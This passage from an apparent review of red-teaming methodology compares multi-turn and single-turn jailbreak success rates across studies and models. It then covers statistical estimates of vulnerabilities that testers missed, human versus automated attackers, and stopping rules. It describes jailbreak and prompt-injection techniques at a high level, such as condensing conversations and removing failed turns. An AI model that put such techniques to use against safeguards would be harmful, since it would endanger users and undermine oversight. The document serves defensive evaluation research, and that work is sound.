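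The X-Teaming run against Claude also finished only 94 of the 159 requests. Its 20.2% therefore represents 19 successes, while EvoFlint's 35.8% represents 57. To match that, X-Teaming would have had to succeed on 38 of the 65 missing requests. That seems unlikely, but Claude's failure rate varied greatly by category, so the 20.2% is too low if the missing requests came mostly from categories where Claude failed more often. The GPT-5.4 run missed only four requests, which could have added at most about two percentage points.

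The Qwen row uses two targets. EvoFlint and X-Teaming targeted Qwen3-32B, while Crescendo, TAP and the other attacks targeted Qwen3.5-27B. EvoFlint and X-Teaming can still be compared with each other, but the other attacks' means are not directly comparable with theirs.

The single GPT-4o judge also helped decide which of EvoFlint's plans survived, so its mistakes could have favoured EvoFlint. Qiao and colleagues support the choice of judge by citing its 84.5% agreement with HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people 93.2% of the time. Even if both figures held for these conversations, the judge's agreement with people could be as low as 78%.

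Finally, each system ran with its own default settings instead of an equal budget. EvoFlint could reuse plans stored during a long search against the same target, and the table doesn't separate the benefit of reuse from the benefit of the extra searching. EvoFlint is probably the stronger attacker against GPT-5.4, where it leads X-Teaming by 42 points and nearly every run finished. The 28-point difference in the means is much weaker evidence of how large its advantage would be under equal conditions.

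### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco compared models instead of attacks. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all of them. This is a selection of their results.

| Model | Single-prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
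| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The two tests ranked the models differently. A bank choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would prefer GPT-5.4 based on the single-prompt results and Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn results. All three Amazon models had lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test, so adding turns doesn't always raise the measured rate.

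Some of the difference probably comes from what the tests contained. Conley and Chang organised the single prompts by manipulation technique and content type, and the conversations by strategy and a separate list of categories. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because doing so would require the same goals in both tests.

The multi-turn success rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7% therefore works out to about 1.2 successes per conversation, but these could be concentrated in a quarter of the conversations or spread across nearly all of them. Attacks within a conversation are also related, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of attacks. Treating GPT-5.4's roughly 466 attacks as independent gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the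 attacks in each conversation always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be nearly nine points. Eight of the 15 models scored between 7.9% and 16.2%, so their order is uncertain.

In Cisco's figures, turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-turn attack success rate. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports this correctly, but Infosecurity Magazine wrongly says that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable.

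Cisco sells security products, and the report promotes the company's own leaderboard and taxonomy of attacks. Conley and Chang also reused existing success labels without rechecking them or reporting their accuracy. Sampling error alone can't explain the largest changes, such as Gemini's 55-point rise, but differences in judge accuracy between models could have affected them.

### Whether conversations beat repeated prompts

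Yang and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that multi-turn attacks have little advantage over repeated single prompts. If they are right, a tester could avoid long conversations by sending more single prompts.

Some later results support them. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one attacker to use up to three turns against a tool-using agent and another to use a single, longer message. During training, their success rates on the hardest tasks peaked at 77.4% and 73.1%, respectively. The single-turn attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens, so it didn't need the extra length. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) condensed human multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which often worked better than the original conversations.

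In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the opening messages from successful conversations and sent the rest to the target in a new chat. On average, about half of the original messages were enough to get the same result. In more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough.

However, a short attack can be hard to find without a conversation. Wei and colleagues note that the removed messages may have helped the attacker discover the later ones, and the condensed human attacks also began as conversations. Both results show that attacks often work without the whole history, but not that an attacker could have found the same prompts by repeated guessing.

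Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, reply to Yang and colleagues more directly. Their attacker removes failed exchanges from the target's history but keeps a note of why they failed. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests in one run of at most 20 queries, while the best rival reached 15.6% with five runs and up to 100 queries. The attacker also won with one run against five on two other targets out of six. This is good evidence that remembering failures can help more than extra attempts. But the rivals were also multi-turn attacks, so the experiment doesn't compare conversations with repeated single prompts.

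*MultiBreak* (2026) compares conversations with single prompts that have the same harmful intent and finds that conversations expose more failures. But it allows only one attempt of each kind, so a six-turn conversation gets six replies from the target and a single prompt gets one. Comparing the conversation with six single prompts would have been fairer.

The EvoFlint table offers some indirect evidence, because TAP can send many single prompts for each request. TAP did almost as well as Crescendo against GPT-4o, but against Claude Sonnet 4.6 it succeeded on five requests, compared with Crescendo's 18. Conversations may therefore matter more against models that resist single prompts well, though the comparison didn't control for budgets or the judge's errors.

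*APort Vault* (2026) avoids judge errors by counting the payments an AI agent carried out. In the test levels that compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks, multi-turn attacks succeeded nearly 14 times as often. Almost all of the difference came from one technique, which succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts and one of 2,184 single-turn attempts. Without it, there were 18 successes in about 34,000 multi-turn attempts and nine in about 36,000 single-turn attempts. The overall difference therefore does not show that multi-turn attacks work better across techniques in general.

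Repeated prompts can't entirely replace conversations, whatever the average success rates, because some failures, such as investment advice that builds up gradually, occur only over several turns. For goals that a single reply can achieve, repeated prompts are a quick first test and a necessary baseline for any claim that a conversation helped.

### Making a comparison fair

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately. In practice, the tester should first fix the goals, what counts as success, what access the attacker has, and how many attempts it gets. Publishing the outcome of every attempt lets other researchers recalculate the rate by conversation or by goal.

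A comparison at equal budgets should state the unit of the budget. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns and adjusts single-turn attacks to make roughly as many calls to the target. Novikova and colleagues also count calls whose replies the attacker later deletes. With 40 calls per goal, the bank could compare 40 single prompts with eight five-turn conversations. At 500 tokens per turn, the target would process about 20,000 tokens for the prompts but 60,000 for the conversations without caching, because it processes the earlier turns again at each new turn. A report should give the number of both calls and tokens, and list separately the compute used for any training or search before the test.

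Researchers comparing attack success rates should use the same attacker model throughout, unless they are comparing attackers. The target's version, instructions and reasoning settings should also match, since Grok's results show how much one setting can matter. The final judge should be different from the one that guided the attack. People should check its verdicts separately for each target and attack, including some replies it judged safe, because checking only flagged replies can't reveal the failures it missed.

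Even in a well-controlled test on 159 goals, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, before accounting for judge errors. Testing both attackers on the same goals helps because researchers can then count the goals on which only one succeeded. If one run stops early, they should compare the attackers only on the goals that both attempted. For EvoFlint and X-Teaming against Claude, that would mean the 94 requests that X-Teaming finished.

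## Estimating what the attacker has missed

Suppose the bank's assistant has ten separate weaknesses. One attacker knows a single trick, which exploits one weakness 95% of the time. Another tries to exploit all ten but succeeds in only 10% of its attempts. The first attacker has a much higher ASR but finds only one weakness, while the second finds all ten given enough attempts. A low ASR may also mean only that the attacker tried the wrong things.

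An ASR also doesn't measure how often the attacker would break a safer model. In Kaur's example, an attacker would break an unsafe model in 90% of runs and an acceptably safe one in 10%. A run that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one, so it is good evidence of safety. If the attacker would instead break the safe model in 85% of runs, a failed run is only 1.5 times as likely with the safe model. To measure the 90%, a tester needs a control, meaning a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers break them.

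### Two estimates from the attacker's own results

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the strategies that have appeared only once. Suppose an attacker has 200 successes, and 12 of them use a strategy that no other success used. Those 12 are the only successes whose strategy would have been new if the other 199 had come first, so the estimated chance that the next success uses a new strategy is 12/200, or 6%.

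The 6% is the chance of discovering a new strategy, not a count of the strategies missed. It could come from one undiscovered strategy or from sixty very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how harmful they are. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester groups attacks into strategies.

With 200 successes the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − *γ*, the error after *N* independent samples is at most

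1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*).

For *N* = 200, the error is at most 36 percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound holds for every possible mix of strategies, so the usual error is much smaller. But lowering the bound to five points would take about 10,000 successes.

The other estimate applies when the attacker has found nothing. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

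*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, the bank's assistant would still fail about 300 times in a month with 100,000 conversations like those in the test.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 25 variations on each of 40 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's approximation counts them as about 294 independent prompts, which raises the bound to roughly 1%. When an attacker adapts to each reply, Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial, so 1,000 queries in 50 campaigns of 20 are 50 trials. If all 50 fail, the bound is 5.8% per campaign.

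### From software testing to red teaming

Software testers had a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to make other software crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to counting insect species in a rainforest, where ecologists use the species they have rarely seen to estimate how many they haven't seen. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses the Good-Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next input reveals a new one.

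Fuzzers, like trained attackers, learn from what has worked, so their inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing and found that the resulting bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. The bias may not shrink in the same way for an attacker whose training is still narrowing its output, so it is safer to finish training before drawing a fresh sample from the attacker.

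*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems and addresses another difficulty. Testers look at their results as they go and tend to stop when the numbers look good. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance, so repeated checks make it wrong more than 5% of the time. The paper gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure, and this bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. In the paper's experiments, the bound held at least 95% of the time throughout testing, including when one session could contain several failures. For one check, GPT-5.6 Sol grouped the failures by whether the same fix would address them, which is useful for developers who have to make the fixes.

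### Why a collapsed attacker looks reassuring

Both estimates apply only to the attacks that this attacker would write. Suppose training has left an attacker using strategy A in 99.9% of its attempts and strategy B in the rest. The developer has fixed A completely, but B still works half the time. The target therefore fails on 0.05% of this attacker's attempts, and the attacker has a 61% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 trials. The tester would report a failure rate below 0.3%, which would be correct for this attacker, but a fraudster who started with B would succeed about half the time.

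The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way, making a test look more complete as the attacker collapses onto fewer strategies. If all 200 successes use one strategy, no strategy has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives a real example. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, which puts the upper bound on its rate of unsafe replies at 3.9%. When the same requests were put in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 replies were unsafe, or 9.3%. A sound bound for English may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in other languages. The 9.3% is also uncertain, because a program translated the requests, a small classifier judged the replies, and no native speaker checked them.

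A fixed list of strategies can give the same false reassurance. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an attacker for software agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies within its first 500 successes. After that, its count of strategies couldn't rise, even if the agents were vulnerable to others. The 108 combinations of category and strategy are more informative, because the attacker had covered more than 95 in one part of the test but only a little over 65 in the other.

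Public benchmarks leave larger gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells, then placed six public benchmarks on it. At least 18 cells had no standard test. An attacker that has tried everything in one of these benchmarks may still have missed most of the grid.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A clean test can still contain information about rare failures, because some queries come closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. For a large enough sample, they find that

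−ln *Q*(*n*) ∝ *n*⁻ᶜ,

where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, and *c* is a constant estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in ten has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 100 has one of 10⁻⁴. A tester who sent each of the 100 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But if the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 1,000 should elicit a failure about 1% of the time, and the riskiest in 10,000 about 10%.

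In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words.

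The forecasts can also help divide a budget between attackers. In 63% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a cheap attacker model or an expensive one would find the riskier query, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability normally takes thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce how many are needed. They alter the target's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each reply by how likely the original target was to write it, relative to the altered one. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of those 50, the estimate is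 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. They report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of about that size, but the method requires access to the target's weights.

They also sent 313 plainly harmful requests to several models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked once with randomness turned off. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Some of the 74% may be false alarms, because a request counts even if the judge wrongly flags just one of its 10,000 replies. However, the same judge flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

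Neither method removes the problem of the collapsed attacker, because a forecast made from A's queries still leaves out B. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, but say that real adversaries may adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

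### People as an outside check

Someone who doesn't share the attacker's habits can show whether its range of attacks was too narrow. The best-known test of this kind is the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study, which Li and colleagues published in August 2024. Experienced red-teamers had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, and a second or third person could try after a partial success or a rejected claim of success. Reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the results. The dataset has 537 successful conversations, some from a separate biosecurity test.

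In the study's headline result, people succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) repeats figures showing that the gap varied considerably by defence. The automated column counts a request as a success if any of six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | People, any number of turns | Six automated attacks, one turn |
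|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

Only the human attackers could take more than one turn, and about 92% of their successful conversations on these requests did. An automated attacker with the same freedom might have closed much of the gap, but Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the obvious candidate, because its code wasn't yet available. They warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better.

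The study is stronger evidence about coverage. A fourth defence, CYGNET, had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for RR. A developer choosing between them by automated results would have picked the one weaker against people.

By 2026 the result had reversed for prompt injection. OpenAI ran its attacker GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human contestants found one in 13%. Some of the difference comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query the target.

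Comparisons like this are also hard to make fair. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. A bank worried about professional fraudsters should care more about the best contestants' results than about the average.

People may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try, as Wallace and colleagues caution. Gaikwad goes further, arguing that automated search can't detect that a harm is missing from its list. GPT-Red is a partial counterexample, since an early version discovered the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. But those attacks were a new strategy for goals that OpenAI had supplied. Gaikwad's argument is more persuasive when the task is to recognise a new kind of harm. For example, someone who has worked in a bank's fraud department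 may know of a swindle that isn't on any list.

Testers don't always use such knowledge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for people drew on expertise in a particular field, while those for AI agents aimed at harm in general. Any difference in what people and agents find may therefore come partly from their instructions.

For multi-turn attacks, no published 2026 study seems to have given people and automated attackers the same goals, targets and number of turns. *AMT-X* says that later attackers such as GOAT and X-Teaming close the gap that Li and colleagues found, but it relies on results from separate experiments. GPT-Red's win doesn't answer the question either, because it came from prompt injection. The experiment would be simple to design, with people and machines each attacking the same targets in one turn and in many.

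### When to stop

No estimate can prove that a search is complete, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an attacker's discovery rate as the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. A tester who divides by money spent instead can compare automated attackers and people on one scale.

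Suppose the bank pays $1 per automated conversation and $100 per hour for a human tester. It works in blocks of 200 conversations and moves on when two blocks in a row each yield fewer than ten new working strategies per $1,000.

| Stage | Cost | New strategies | New per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, block 1 | $200 | 9 | 45 |
| Block 2 | $200 | 4 | 20 |
| Block 3 | $200 | 1 | 5 |
| Block 4 | $200 | 0 | 0 |
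| Second attacker, block 5 | $200 | 5 | 25 |
| Block 6 | $200 | 1 | 5 |
| Block 7 | $200 | 0 | 0 |
| People, 20 hours | $2,000 | 2 | 1 |

After block 4, the first attacker appears to have finished, with 14 strategies. The second then finds six more, which shows that the assistant still had weaknesses the first had missed. The second attacker should use a different model and method, because another run of the first would probably miss the same weaknesses. It also shouldn't have access to the first attacker's findings.

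The overlap between two attackers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both missed. Suppose each attacker found 14 working strategies, and eight of them were the same. The first attacker then found 8/14, or 57%, of what the second found. If it also found 57% of all the working strategies, there are about 14/0.57, or 25, in total. The two attackers together found 20, so they missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Two attackers with similar habits will share more strategies than independent attackers would, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

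The human testers cost the most per discovery, so a rule based on cost alone would drop them first. The bank should reserve hours for them at the start and choose people who know banking. The human testers should also read a sample of the conversations that the judge passed, and check whether the supposedly new strategies are really different. If they find a new strategy or kind of harm, the tester gives it to both attackers and runs another block with each.

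Some cost-saving rules interfere with the estimates. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a system that stops testing for a type of weakness as soon as it has confirmed one case. Every type it finds then appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 100% however thorough the search has been. A tester who wants a useful estimate has to let the attacker keep looking for types it has already found, for at least part of the test.

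The bank can stop when neither attacker is finding new strategies and the people have found nothing new in their latest session. Because it has been checking results after every block, it should use a bound that allows for repeated checks, or finish with a fresh run whose size it fixed in advance. Its report should name the attackers, the judge, the budget and the stopping rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists these, along with how far attempts depend on one another, among the things a reader needs before extrapolating from single attempts to repeated ones. If the money runs out at block 5, the report should say that the test ended for that reason while the second attacker was still finding new strategies.
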